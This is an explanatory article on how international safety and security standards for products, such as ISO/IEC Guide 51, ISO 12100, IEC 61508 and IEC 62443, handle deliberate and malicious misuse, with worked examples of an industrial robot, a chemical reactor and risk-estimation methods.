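# Safety standards, security standards and the malicious misuse of products

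## What do "safety" and "security" mean in product standards?

Engineers use two separate groups of technical standards to stop products from hurting people. Safety standards deal with accidents caused by broken parts, software faults or predictable human mistakes, while security standards deal with attackers who break into a product or tamper with it. Each group has its own committees, methods and vocabulary.

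In *Standard*, the Croatian standards body HZN defines a standard as a document that sets out rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use, drafted by consensus and approved by a recognised body. The two most important international organisations here are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which covers most fields, and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which covers electrical and electronic technology. Both are federations of national bodies and leave the drafting to technical committees. The European Union's regulation on standardisation (European Union, 2012) names three European organisations: CEN for general matters, CENELEC for electrical ones and ETSI for telecommunications. CEN often adopts an ISO text unchanged, which is why a European machinery standard can have a name like EN ISO 12100.

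Product standards are not law by themselves. ISO (2019) describes its own standards as voluntary, and national law takes precedence over them. A standard gains legal force when a legislator attaches consequences to it. In the European Union, legislation on a group of products sets "essential requirements" in general terms, and the Commission then asks CEN, CENELEC or ETSI to write a standard that supplies the technical detail. According to the European Commission's *Harmonised standards*, the result is a harmonised standard, whose reference must appear in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities presume that a product built to such a standard meets the corresponding requirements, and member states must let the product circulate freely.

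Manufacturers may still choose another technical solution, but they then have to prove that the product meets the requirements, according to *European standards* by EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency. That burden gives them a strong practical reason to follow a voluntary standard. So it matters what a committee counts as a safety problem, because many manufacturers will check for those problems and may not look much further.

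### Safety, risk and harm

Safety committees work from a shared idea of safety, set out in ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014). Better known as Guide 51, it is a manual for writing standards rather than a standard for any product. A joint group from ISO's consumer policy committee and IEC's safety committee prepared it. It contains both requirements, which IEC committees must follow, and guidance. IEC guides mark requirements with "shall" and guidance with "should".

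The definitions build on one another, and an industrial robot can illustrate them. The robot is a large jointed arm that lifts metal parts from one machine to the next. A fence with a maintenance gate surrounds it, and a network connection lets engineers change its settings from an office.

ISO and IEC define harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a machine's moving arm. A hazardous situation exists when someone is exposed to the hazard, for instance by standing within the arm's reach, and a hazardous event is one that can cause harm, such as the arm swinging round. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on how often people are exposed, how likely the hazardous event is, and whether anyone could avoid or limit the injury. A slow arm carries less risk than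 a fast one partly because a person has time to step back.

Safety means "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Tolerable risk is the level that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society, so no single number applies everywhere. Committees weigh the ideal of absolute safety against what is achievable, along with cost and fitness for purpose, and they need to revisit the level when technology makes a lower risk affordable. ISO/IEC advise drafters against using "safe" as a label where it adds nothing, since buyers may read it as a promise of no risk. For example, they prefer "protective helmet" to "safety helmet".

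Drafters must consider two ways of using a product. Intended use follows the information supplied with the product or, where there is none, generally understood patterns of usage. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour.

From there the procedure runs in a loop:

1. Identify the likely users and anyone else whom the product affects, including vulnerable consumers such as children.
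2. Identify the intended use and assess the reasonably foreseeable misuse.
3. Identify each hazard, from installation through to disposal.
4. Estimate and evaluate the risk from each hazard.
5. If a risk is not tolerable, reduce it, and repeat until it is.

A committee writing a standard for one type of product can assess the known hazards itself and prescribe the remedies. Alternatively, it can give manufacturers a method and leave them to find the hazards in their own designs.

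The remedies have a fixed order of priority: inherently safe design, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. For the robot, that means building a lighter or weaker arm if the job allows it, then adding the fence, and only then printing a warning in the manual. Safe design comes first because measures built into the product are likely to keep working, whereas even well-designed guards "can fail or be violated", and users may not follow instructions.

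Guide 51 also sorts safety standards by breadth. A basic safety standard covers concepts and principles for a wide range of products. A group safety standard covers several products, or a family of similar ones, that concern more than one committee. A product safety standard covers one product or family within a single committee's scope. A fourth category covers standards on other subjects that contain some safety clauses. Each narrower standard should refer to the broader ones where it can, so that committees do not solve the same problem in incompatible ways.

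Machinery engineers use a similar scheme with letters, which the Norwegian University of Science and Technology describes in its *Laws and Regulations*. Type A standards give basic concepts and design principles. Type B standards deal with one safety aspect, such as noise or safety distances, or with one kind of safeguard, such as interlocks. Type C standards give detailed requirements for a particular machine or group of machines. The fenced robot falls under all three types.

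### Functional safety

Engineers use the term functional safety for protection that has to detect a danger and respond to it, unlike a fence, which works just by being there. Electropedia's *functional safety* (2013), an entry in IEC's official dictionary, defines it as the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs.

IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2005), an introduction to the IEC 61508 series, distinguishes functional safety from other kinds of safety using the example of an electric motor that might overheat. A sensor that cuts the power before the windings get too hot provides functional safety. Insulation that withstands the heat also provides safety, and may protect against the same hazard, but it doesn't count as functional safety.

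A second example in the same introduction shows what an engineer has to specify. A machine has a rotating blade under a hinged cover, which the operator lifts to clean the blade. Lifting the cover cuts the motor's power and applies a brake. A hazard analysis might establish that the brake must act before the cover has risen more than 5 mm and that the blade must stop within one second. These requirements describe the safety function, meaning what the system has to do. A risk assessment then sets the safety integrity, meaning how likely the system must be to perform that function when needed. The required integrity is high if the operator lifts the cover many times a day and could lose a hand in a failure, and lower if the worst outcome is a bruise once a month.

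In the current edition of IEC 61508, which IEC published in 2010, designers assign each safety function a safety integrity level, and each level has a numerical target for dangerous failures. The standard sets a lower limit on these targets. For a system that has to act only occasionally, the limit is an average probability of 10<sup>-5</sup>, or one in 100,000, that it fails dangerously when called upon. For a system that works frequently or continuously, the limit is 10<sup>-9</sup> dangerous failures per hour, or one in a billion hours. IEC regards these figures as the best that a relatively complex system can achieve at present.

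On the robot, an interlock that stops the arm when the gate opens and a drive that keeps the arm below a set speed are both safety functions. Both may depend on software that someone with network access might be able to change. IEC's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2019), a technical report on using safety and security standards together, records "considerable concerns" among its committee about security incidents that affect safety functions, as more industrial systems become connected.

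### Security, and the trouble with the words

IEC's *Security aspects* (2023), or Guide 120, is the security counterpart to Guide 51. It has a similar hierarchy of basic, group and product publications, and it uses Guide 51's definitions of harm and safety word for word. It defines security as a condition that results from protective measures and ensures "a state of inviolability from hostile acts or influences". An attack is an attempt to destroy, expose, alter, disable or steal an asset, or to access or use it without authorisation. An asset can be data as well as a machine, so a security failure need not injure anybody.

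That definition depends on hostility, though IEC makes it slightly less clear by adding a note that hostile acts or influences can be unintentional. IEC's dictionary instead distinguishes safety from security by the direction of the risk. Electropedia's *safety* (2013) defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk to the outside from the units under consideration, such as a robot. Electropedia's *security* (2013) defines security as freedom from unacceptable risk to those units from the outside.

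The two approaches often give the same result, but one depends on whether somebody is hostile and the other on what is in danger. The results differ for a lightning strike on the robot's control cabinet, which is a security matter by the dictionary's wording because it threatens the machine from outside, even though there is no attacker.

Translation makes things worse because many languages have only one word for safety and security, as both dictionary entries note. German has *Sicherheit*, Spanish *seguridad* and Swedish *säkerhet*. The French title of IEC 61508 translates functional safety as *sécurité fonctionnelle*, and French also uses *sécurité* for protection against intruders. Members of an international committee can therefore agree on a sentence but understand it differently. English has two words, but English speakers don't use them consistently either. IEC found that the meanings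 of "safety" and "security" varied enough between standards and guides to make the documents hard to apply together to one manufacturing system.

### The main families

Six standards or series come up repeatedly in discussions of where safety ends and security begins. The first four belong to safety.

- ISO 12100 covers machinery. ISO (2010) set out in it the basic terminology and a method of risk assessment and risk reduction for machine designers, and the type B and type C standards build on it. A revision is under way, with publication of ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), now a draft, planned for April 2027.
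- IEC 61508 covers functional safety in electrical, electronic and programmable systems, whatever the industry, and committees in particular sectors adapt it. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for a third edition.
- ISO 26262 is the functional safety standard for road vehicles. As the software company itemis explains in *Functional Safety*, the concern is with malfunctions, such as a failed component or a corrupt signal.
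- ISO 21448 also covers road vehicles, but deals with hazards that arise when nothing has malfunctioned, as when a working camera fails to recognise a pedestrian against a low sun.
- IEC 62443 covers the security of industrial automation and control systems, including the networks that connect them.
- ISO/SAE 21434, which ISO wrote jointly with the engineering society SAE International, covers cybersecurity in the design and upkeep of road vehicles.

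### One robot, three cases

The robot behind its fence can injure somebody in at least three ways that involve a human decision.

In the first case, a part has jammed and a worker is in a hurry. Opening the gate would stop the robot arm and delay the work by several minutes, so the worker reaches past the guard while the robot is running, and the arm hits the worker. The worker broke a rule but meant no harm. A designer can predict that people under time pressure will take shortcuts like this, so it is reasonably foreseeable misuse, which falls under safety.

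In the second case, an intruder gets into the factory's network and raises the robot's speed limits. The arm moves faster than the designers assumed when they calculated how quickly it could stop, and it hits a technician. This is an attack on a product, because someone without authority has altered the machine. Keeping the intruder out is a job for security, but safety engineers were also trying to prevent this kind of injury.

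In the third and hardest case, the robot's owner, who is entitled to operate it, deliberately uses the unaltered robot to injure someone. This is hostile use of a working product. Like the intrusion, it is malicious misuse, which means any use of a product, or interference with it, that is meant to cause harm.

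## Where do safety standards stop when harm is deliberate?

The intruder who raises the robot's speed limits and the owner who turns the unaltered robot on someone both mean to cause harm. Safety standards differ on what a designer should do about such people. ISO/IEC's general guide for drafters, from which both organisations started, does not cover the subject. ISO explicitly excludes attackers from machinery safety, while IEC requires functional safety engineers to look for malicious acts and then refers them to security standards for the remedy. A few phrases account for most of the difference between the two.

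### Guide 51 and predictable behaviour

The 2014 edition of ISO/IEC Guide 51 does not contain the words "malice", "crime" or "security", and no clause excludes attackers. Its definition of harm depends only on the result, so an injury counts whether a robot's arm swung by accident or because someone intended it. Any limit on the guide's coverage of deliberate harm has to come from its definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse, which requires that the misuse "can result from readily predictable human behaviour".

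The first edition of the guide, ISO/IEC's *Guidelines for the inclusion of safety aspects in standards* (1990), worded this differently. It defined misuse as use "under conditions or for purposes not intended by the supplier" that might happen because of "common human behaviour", alone or in combination with a design that induced it. A child climbing a chest of drawers like a ladder fits this definition well, since the open drawers invite climbing and children commonly climb. The definition is a poor fit for a stabbing, because nothing about a kitchen knife induces its owner to stab anyone and hardly any owners do.

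In 1999 ISO/IEC removed the references to design and purposes from its 1990 wording, and replaced "common" with "readily predictable". "Purposes" was the word that came closest to describing what a user wanted to achieve, but the new phrase can cover behaviour that is predictable without being common. For example, a company that sells a million kitchen knives can predict that a few buyers will threaten somebody with one. Taken literally, the 1999 wording leaves slightly more room for malicious use than the 1990 wording, although there is no sign in either text that the drafters intended this.

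The 2014 edition kept the test of predictability and added two notes. Under the first, the behaviour of all types of users counts, including the elderly, children and people with disabilities. According to the second, consumer safety specialists increasingly use the term "reasonably foreseeable use" to cover both intended use and foreseeable misuse.

The examples suggest that the drafters had in mind people who might misunderstand a product or be unable to use it as planned. Much of the rest of the guide suggests the same. Committees have to consider uses that are predictable from the "collective experience of the end user population". Before drafting, they should gather accident data, injury and recall records, studies of human behaviour and body measurements, but the list does not include crime statistics. The guide's example of a misused product is bleach that somebody has swallowed. Even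 sodium fluoroacetate, a deadly poison, appears only in a sample warning to protect people who carry out laboratory tests.

Read literally, Guide 51 treats violence that a supplier can readily predict as foreseeable misuse, because nothing in the guide excludes it. The guide can also be read in context as dealing with mistakes, ignorance and shortcuts. The text gives more support to this second reading, but only through examples and omissions, and a committee that wanted to include attackers could do so without contradicting any clause.

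By late 2026 there was no sign that ISO/IEC had begun a revision of Guide 51 that might settle the matter. ISO/IEC confirmed the 2014 edition in November 2019. Another periodic review opened on 15 October 2024, but the catalogue entry lists no successor project. A newer guide, IEC's *Guidelines for safety-related risk assessment and risk reduction for collaborative safety system* (2026), supplements Guide 51 for settings where people and machines reduce risk together.

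### Machinery safety and the criminal act

A machine designer who follows ISO 12100 begins by setting the limits of the machine, which include its intended use and any reasonably foreseeable misuse. In 2018 ISO published a technical report, ISO/TR 22100-4, to help manufacturers address cyberattacks that could make a machine dangerous. The report, which the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted without changes in 2024, offers guidance but no detailed specifications. It also gives the clearest account of how ISO 12100 applies to deliberate attacks.

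ISO argues that machinery safety standards exclude intentional violations of a machine, such as sabotage or spying, because the legislation they support excludes them. That legislation, which governs placing machines on the market, covers only intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. ISO calls every intentional violation "de facto a criminal act which is outside the scope of current safety legislation". By the same reasoning, it does not count attacks on a machine's IT systems as reasonably foreseeable misuse.

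An explanatory recital at the start of the European Union's 2006 Machinery Directive limits the directive to a machine's intended purpose or "a purpose which can reasonably be foreseen". The safety requirements apply only when a hazard exists under the conditions the manufacturer foresaw or in "foreseeable abnormal situations".

Neither passage mentions crime. The argument therefore also depends on the premise that a manufacturer cannot reasonably foresee a criminal purpose, which ISO asserts without defending. This premise is hard to reconcile with the report's introduction, where ISO describes attacks as a growing potential threat to machine safety. ISO says that somebody with remote access could raise speeds or forces to dangerous levels, lower a temperature so far that food becomes contaminated, or falsify error messages. Manufacturers already know about these possibilities, and ISO considers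 it reasonable for them to take precautions.

The exclusion makes more sense as a division of labour than as a statement about what anyone can foresee. That division depends on the law. ISO wrote of "current" safety legislation, and the argument would lose its main support if legislators began to require protection against attacks. The committee could reconsider the exclusion in the revision of ISO 12100 now under way.

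The division has an odd result when the same thing can happen by mistake or on purpose. ISO includes human error in adjusting a machine's settings in the normal safety assessment, so a robot's designer should consider that an engineer might type the wrong speed limit into the control system. If an intruder enters the same number from outside, ISO 12100 does not cover the event, even though only the intent differs and the arm moves just as fast and hits just as hard.

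### Why ISO keeps the assessments apart

ISO does have practical reasons for separating the two subjects, and it compares them on four points.

Machinery safety aims to prevent accidents and protect health, while IT security aims to protect availability, integrity and confidentiality, which means keeping a system running, its data unaltered and its secrets safe. For example, a thief who copies a robot's program breaches its security without putting anyone in danger.

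Safety risks and the measures against them are transparent, while security risks and measures are not obvious, and suppliers do not share them with the machine's user. A warning on a robot's fence works because everybody can read it, but a public list of weaknesses in the robot's controller would mostly help intruders.

ISO describes safety as "rather static", because intended use and foreseeable misuse change slowly, and security as a "moving target". The robot's arm will weigh the same next year, but by then somebody may have found a new way into its controller.

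Safety and security also differ in who is responsible for them. The manufacturer takes most safety measures before the customer first uses the machine. Security measures continue throughout the machine's life and come from the manufacturer, the integrator who combines machines into a production system, the user and any company that services the equipment. The manufacturer cannot prevent every threat alone, because the customer may later connect the machine to a badly protected network.

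These are good reasons to use a different method for security assessments and to repeat them more often. They do not justify ignoring attackers in safety design, and ISO does not claim that they do. Manufacturers whose machines may have IT vulnerabilities should take attacks into account, particularly where an attack could affect safety, but ISO wants them to do this in a separate assessment.

The designer first carries out the ordinary safety assessment under ISO 12100 and chooses the design measures and safeguards. Somebody then carries out the security assessment, checking those measures for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. For the robot, the safety assessment might lead to an interlock on the gate and a limit on the arm's speed, and the security assessment would cover whether a person on the factory network could disable either one. This order makes sense because nobody has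 a full list of the protective functions that need defending until the safety work is complete.

ISO also borrows the order of remedies from ISO 12100. Manufacturers should first design the vulnerability out, then limit any that remain, and finally inform the user about the residual risk. The simplest way to remove a vulnerability is to remove a connection. ISO suggests checking whether the machine needs to be connected at all, whether the connection must be permanent, and whether a read-only link would do.

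According to ISO, a machine with no direct or indirect interface to an outside IT system can count as not vulnerable to IT attacks. Even a socket that nobody normally uses is an indirect interface. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016*, a book chapter on the two functional safety standards, describes how the Stuxnet malware got into a closely guarded nuclear centrifuge plant in Iran in 2010. The likely route was a USB stick that an authorised person plugged in.

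ISO also sorts threats by motive and rates how relevant each is to machine safety. It rates stealing know-how as not relevant, economic sabotage as "unlikely but possible" to affect safety, and an attack meant to damage infrastructure or people, such as terrorism, as likely to affect it. ISO also gives the "unlikely but possible" rating to an attack meant to create a hazard for the machine, its operator or bystanders. The report does not explain why an attempt to endanger an operator should be no more relevant to safety than an attempt to cost the company money.

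Some deliberate harm falls outside both safety and security assessments. ISO/TR 22100-4 does not cover people who physically bypass or defeat protective measures, and it defines an attack as an attempt to gain unauthorised access. By ISO's reasoning, an owner who uses a robot to injure somebody goes beyond foreseeable misuse, because the act is criminal, but does not attack the machine, because the owner already has access to it.

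### Malevolent action in IEC 61508

Functional safety engineers, by contrast, have to consider deliberate harm. Clause 7.4.2.3 of the 2010 edition of IEC 61508-1, the general part of the series, requires them to determine the hazards of the equipment and its control system in every reasonably foreseeable situation, including faults, foreseeable misuse and "malevolent or unauthorised action". The clause uses "shall", so it is binding on anyone who claims to comply.

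That list includes malevolent action separately from foreseeable misuse. IEC therefore agrees with ISO that an attack is not misuse, but draws a different conclusion. Under ISO's approach, safety designers need to consider a harmful act only if it qualifies as misuse, whereas under IEC's they need to consider any reasonably foreseeable circumstance, which can include a crime.

*Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* uses a chemical reactor to illustrate why an intruder belongs in the hazard analysis. The reaction gives off heat, so an intruder could create a hazard directly by letting in more reactants until the temperature becomes dangerous. The reactor also has a safety function that detects overheating, shuts off the supply and opens a vent. An intruder could disable this protection before anything goes wrong by blocking the temperature signal, or by changing the program so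 that only some of these actions happen. Repeated interference could also make a rare fault happen every day. This would invalidate the frequencies behind the original risk estimate, which is a problem for any method that depends on probability.

IEC 61508's provisions for identifying a threat are much stronger than its provisions for dealing with one. If the hazard analysis identifies malevolent or unauthorised action as reasonably foreseeable, the standard recommends but does not require a security threats analysis. If that analysis finds threats, the standard likewise recommends a vulnerability analysis to specify security requirements. For guidance on both, it refers to IEC 62443, the industrial security series. The scope of IEC 61508-1 also states that the standard does not specify requirements for security policies or services.

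The other parts of the series add very little. Part 2, on hardware, has no clause on security. Part 3, on software, has a clause requiring the safety manual for a software element to include details of any security measures implemented against listed threats, but the clause does not require any such measures. The wording supports the book chapter's conclusion that IEC 61508 requires no specific action to improve cybersecurity.

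IEC went further in the 2016 version of IEC 61511, its functional safety standard for process plants such as refineries. The standard requires a security risk assessment of the safety system that describes threats, including intentional attacks and unintended events caused by human error. It also requires the design to provide the necessary resilience against the risks identified.

Even so, the measures in both standards are inadequate, according to the chapter, which compares them with weaknesses that Chatham House, the London institute for international affairs, recorded at nuclear power plants in 2015. Staff charged phones from USB ports in control rooms, equipment kept its factory passwords, and insiders could introduce malware on purpose. IEC 61511 requires control of access to sensitive systems but contains no guidance on who should have it. This is a serious gap when the attacker is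 an employee with a valid login.

The third edition of IEC 61508 will not change this arrangement much. In *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Ladkin (2022) reported that IEC had released a draft to its national committees and predicted that parts of it would make "some people very unhappy". IEC circulated a later draft for voting between February and May 2025. The later draft's scope requires engineers to consider malevolent and unauthorised actions during the hazard and risk analysis, across all relevant phases of the system's life, but excludes the precautions needed to stop unauthorised people from damaging functional safety.

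IEC's 2025 draft contained one stronger sentence: if a cybersecurity assessment has identified a reasonably foreseeable risk, "it is essential that measures be taken" in all relevant phases to protect functional safety. That sentence does not appear in the scope given in IEC's catalogue entry for the final version. According to that scope, the series has no requirements of its own for malevolent action arising from a security risk, apart from the binding ones in the hazard and risk analysis. The catalogue summary may omit text that remains in the standard, so the final version may still contain the sentence.

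The final version also broadens the scope by changing the 2025 draft's "cybersecurity risk" to "security risk", which can include a saboteur who physically enters the factory. For security requirements and guidance, IEC refers readers to IEC 62443 and to the ISO/IEC 27000 family on information security.

Voting on the final text closed on 13 November 2026. The catalogue still listed the edition as in development then, so the 2010 edition remains the published one.

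### Deliberate acts without malice

ISO's phrases "intentional abuse" and "intentional violation" do not separate malicious acts from other deliberate ones, a distinction that designers need. An act is deliberate if the person means to do it, and malicious if the person also means it to cause harm. A worker who reaches past a robot's guard to free a jammed part acts deliberately but does not mean to hurt anyone.

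Safety standards cover workers who deliberately violate a guard. ISO/IEC Guide 51 warns that people may violate guards, and since they normally do so on purpose, the guide must deal with more than slips and misunderstandings. ISO/IEC also anticipate the supplier's complaint that customers do not use the product as intended, and answer that designers should consider known, predictable behaviour anyway.

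The same applies to someone who ties back the switch on the robot's gate so that production can continue with the gate open. This deliberately defeats a safety device and may break company rules or the law. But if the gate stops the line every few minutes, a designer can easily predict that someone will do it. The designer can make the switch harder to defeat or, better, remove the reason to defeat it, for instance by providing a way to clear jams from outside the fence.

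Read literally, the exclusion of "intentional violation" in ISO/TR 22100-4 would let a manufacturer ignore this worker as well as the saboteur. ISO probably didn't mean that, since its examples are sabotage and spying, and elsewhere the document refers to people with "nefarious or criminal intent". The word "malicious" would have been clearer.

ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, defines reasonably foreseeable misuse almost as Guide 51 does, but a note in its 2019 edition adds that such misuse can be intentional or unintentional. For example, a nurse who silences a monitor because its constant false alarms are distracting has misused it intentionally, and the manufacturer should have expected that.

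IEC 62366-1, a usability standard for medical devices, also sets a limit at what it calls abnormal use. This is a conscious act, or a conscious failure to act, that goes against normal use and that the manufacturer cannot reasonably control any further through the design of the user interface. Examples include sabotage and reckless use. The limit therefore depends on what the manufacturer could still do as well as on what the user did. This is practical because manufacturers know more about their design options than about a stranger's motives. However, it also groups reckless users with saboteurs, although only saboteurs want to hurt someone.

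IEC 61508 separates malice from lack of authorisation by referring to "malevolent *or* unauthorised action". A technician who raises the robot's speed limit without permission, to catch up on a late order, is acting without authorisation but not malevolently. An operator with a valid password who swings the arm at a colleague is malevolent, even though they are authorised to use the controls. As worded, the clause covers both cases when engineers identify hazards, so it includes some harm that ISO's definition of an attack would not cover.

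The table sets out how the wording in each document treats malice.

| Standard | Wording | Treatment of malice |
|---|---|---|
| Guide 51 (2014), ISO/IEC | Misuse can result from "readily predictable human behaviour" | Unmentioned |
| ISO 12100 (2010), as ISO explained it in 2018 | Covers intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse | Excluded by interpretation |
| ISO/TR 22100-4 (2018), ISO | Intentional violation is "de facto a criminal act" | Excluded from the safety assessment; IT attacks passed on to a separate security assessment |
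| IEC 61508-1 (2010) | Hazards include those from "malevolent or unauthorised action" | Included when identifying hazards, then passed on to IEC 62443 |
| IEC 61508-1, third edition, IEC | No requirements on malevolent action beyond the hazard and risk analysis | Included when identifying hazards, then passed on to security standards |
| IEC 61511-1 (2016) | Security risk assessment includes "intentional attacks" | Included for attacks on the safety system; guidance passed on to security documents |
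| ISO 14971 (2019) | Foreseeable misuse can be intentional or unintentional | Unmentioned in the definition of misuse |
| IEC 62366-1 (2015) | Abnormal use includes sabotage | Excluded from what user-interface design has to control |

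## Why is malicious intent hard to fit into a safety risk assessment?

ISO leaves attackers out of machinery safety on the legal ground that an attack is a crime. Attacks are also technically hard to fit into a safety assessment, which combines the severity of an injury with its probability. Engineers usually get the probability by counting past failures, and they have no comparable count for whether someone will decide to break in.

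### Where the numbers come from

The safety integrity levels (SILs) in IEC 61508 run from 1 to 4, and each covers a tenfold range of failure rates. The table gives a probability per demand for functions that act no more than once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, and an hourly rate for those that act more often or continuously, such as the robot's speed limiter.

| SIL | Probability of dangerous failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
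|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10<sup>-2</sup> to 10<sup>-1</sup> | 10<sup>-6</sup> to 10<sup>-5</sup> |
| 2 | 10<sup>-3</sup> to 10<sup>-2</sup> | 10<sup>-7</sup> to 10<sup>-6</sup> |
| 3 | 10<sup>-4</sup> to 10<sup>-3</sup> | 10<sup>-8</sup> to 10<sup>-7</sup> |
| 4 | 10<sup>-5</sup> to 10<sup>-4</sup> | 10<sup>-9</sup> to 10<sup>-8</sup> |

How reliable a rarely used safety function must be depends on how often the danger arises and how often people can tolerate the resulting hazard, according to Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, which reproduces IEC's explanation. Suppose a reactor overheats once in ten years, and its operator can tolerate an uncontrolled overheating once in 20,000 years. The shutdown system may then fail in one demand out of 2,000, which is within SIL 3. If the reactor overheated every year, the system could fail in only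 one demand out of 20,000, which would require SIL 4. The required level therefore depends on how often the reactor overheats, which somebody with access to the controls might be able to change.

These bands apply to random hardware failures, as itemis explains. If a factory runs thousands of identical relays, a fairly steady proportion will fail each year. A mistake in the specification or the software is a systematic fault, which is present in every copy from the start and causes problems whenever the right conditions occur. Probabilities don't meaningfully describe such faults, according to itemis, so IEC 61508 also requires stricter development methods at each higher level. Functional safety engineers therefore already deal with one large class of dangers without calculating probabilities.

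### How an intruder changes the calculation

Ladkin (2017), in *The Notion of Security Risk*, gives the example of a protective device in a large building that cuts off the electricity when it detects a leakage current. Experience suggests that the device malfunctions once a year, and the safety analysis uses that frequency. But engineers can reprogram the device on site, and an intruder finds a way to reprogram it through the building's smart meter, causing a malfunction. Staff reset or replace the device, and the next day the intruder does it again. The device now malfunctions 365 times as often as the analysis assumed, although nothing is wrong with the hardware.

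An attack can also invalidate the assumption that faults are independent. Suppose, using invented figures, that two separate channels can each stop the robot when its gate opens, and that each fails once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both channels fail together once in a million demands. But if both run the same software and an intruder installs an exploit that disables it, both will fail every time.

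Even a small chance of such an attack would dominate the result. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the exploit is in place when somebody opens the gate, the chance of a joint failure is also about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the original figure. Better hardware would barely reduce it, because nearly all the risk now comes from the attack, and nobody has measured how likely that is.

Engineers already worry about common cause failures, in which one event, such as a power cut, disables several components. The third edition of IEC 61508's hardware part adds requirements on these failures, according to Genorma's catalogue entry for *IEC 61508-2 ED3*. But Walkington and Sugavanam (2019) warn in *Developing a Combined Lifecycle Management Approach for Both Functional Safety and Security* that a cyberattack could affect emergency equipment, such as fire-water pumps and telecommunications, as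 well as the safety system.

Some safety analyses are poorly suited to finding dangerous combinations of failures. Langner (2017), an industrial security specialist, criticises analysts who check that no single component's failure can have unacceptable consequences and then stop. When asked what would happen if another critical component failed at the same time, they often answer that this is "beyond the single failure assumption". Two well-separated components seldom fail together by accident, but an attacker can choose to disable both.

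For very demanding systems, the difference between accidents and attacks may be smaller than these examples suggest. In *The Intertwining of Safety and Security*, a mailing-list discussion, Honeywell engineer Driscoll (2016) argued that when engineers have to consider failures as rare as about one in ten million hours, nature can produce almost anything a human adversary could. He concluded that a system correctly designed for safety would cover most of the security threats that affect safety. He made an exception for coordinated attacks on independent components, which would include an exploit that disables both of the robot's channels. Chris Johnson of the University of Glasgow added another exception for repeated, strategically planned attacks. Driscoll replied that natural faults can be persistent too, and recalled seeing a very rare type recur several times a minute. His reply answers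 Johnson's point about repetition but not about planning.

### Rating what is possible

Ladkin's objection to using probability starts with a hidden flaw that causes harm whenever a system enters a certain state. In ordinary use, the system will enter that state at some rate, even if nobody knows the rate, so engineers can reasonably speak of a probability of harm. Once someone has found a way to force the system into that state, the chance of harm depends on whether a person with enough skill, access and motivation decides to do it. Ladkin asks how an engineer could estimate the probability that such a person has just quarrelled with a lover and wants to damage something. Such social facts can change overnight without any change to the machine.

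Braband, working at Siemens, reached a similar conclusion in *Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation* (2017). Past data are a poor guide because one newly discovered vulnerability can immediately change the threat, and because targeted attacks are not random. Railway suppliers also need a safety authority to accept their assessments, and subjective probabilities are hard to defend during approval.

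Ladkin proposes instead to rate how close a vulnerability is to causing harm, on five levels:

1. Nobody knows about the vulnerability.
2. Somebody knows about it, but nobody has an exploit, meaning a way to use it to cause the hazard.
3. An exploit exists.
4. There is also a way to get the exploit into the particular system.
5. The exploit is installed and only has to run.

An attack from outside, such as flooding a system with requests, does not require installing anything, so level 3 is the highest level for such attacks. Ladkin combines the level with the severity of the hazard, which comes from the existing safety analysis. The rating also records whether the attack is external or internal, and whether it can run automatically or needs a person to trigger it. For the building's protective device, a working exploit and a route through the smart meter would mean level 4, whatever anyone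 believes about intruders' motives. Removing the only route would lower it to level 3.

Ladkin calls this approach possibilistic, a term taken from Lee Clarke's book *Worst Cases* (2006). Railway engineers now use a similar method. In Europe's Rail's *SP SEC Initial Risk Assessment 1.1 Released* (2026), the initial assessment rates the worst impact of a successful attack and uses the highest rating from any impact category.

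Ladkin's scale has practical weaknesses. An engineer who finds fifty level 4 vulnerabilities of the same severity cannot use the scale to decide which to fix first. Nobody can list the level 1 vulnerabilities, which are unknown by definition. Ladkin suggests estimating their number with methods like those for undiscovered software bugs, but this would reintroduce some statistics. The proposal also requires engineers to reduce the risk to an acceptable level without defining one. They can compare a failure rate with a target such as once in 20,000 years, but level 4 has no equivalent target.

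A German railway guideline from 2015, described by Braband, gives engineers a clearer rule that doesn't require them to calculate the probability of an attack. It builds on the security levels in IEC 62443, which mostly describe how capable an attacker the system has to withstand. Engineers score a realistic attacker's resources and knowledge separately. For example, medium resources combined with system-specific knowledge give level 3 out of 4. They subtract one level if the attacker would need access to the site, could be traced afterwards, or could have at most a limited effect on safety. The operator and the safety authority still have to make a social judgement about which attackers are realistic, but they make it openly instead of hiding it in a failure rate.

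### Estimating the likelihood anyway

Many security analysts do estimate likelihood. Cusimano and Gale (2018), in *Addressing the Security Requirements in Functional Safety Standard IEC 61511-1:2016*, reject the view that deliberate acts are impossible to assess, and ask how anyone could otherwise plan security for the Olympic Games. Their solution is to split likelihood into threat and vulnerability. A common version of the formula is:

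risk = probability of an attack × probability that it succeeds × consequence

The FAIR framework, which Cusimano and Gale recommend, divides these terms further. It splits threat into how often attackers come into contact with the target and how likely they are to then act, and it splits vulnerability into the attackers' capability and the strength of the defences. *Risk Analysis for Critical Asset Protection* (McGill, Ayyub and Kaminskiy, 2007) sets out a full quantitative framework for protecting infrastructure, which ends with a comparison of costs and benefits.

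Splitting the problem up is useful because engineers can test defences and calculate consequences. But the assessment still needs the probability that an attacker will act, which Ladkin says engineering cannot estimate.

Cusimano and Gale partly concede this when they explain their method. A team of operators, engineers and IT staff starts with the dangerous outcomes in a plant's safety analysis, then works out who could cause each one and how. The team scores severity on the same scale as the safety analysis, but because "there is no database of frequencies for cyber events", its likelihood scores mainly rank the threats against one another. Walkington and Sugavanam, safety specialists at the engineering company ABB, likewise contrast a safety measure that reduces risk by a factor of 200 with cyber risks that analysts rate only as high or low.

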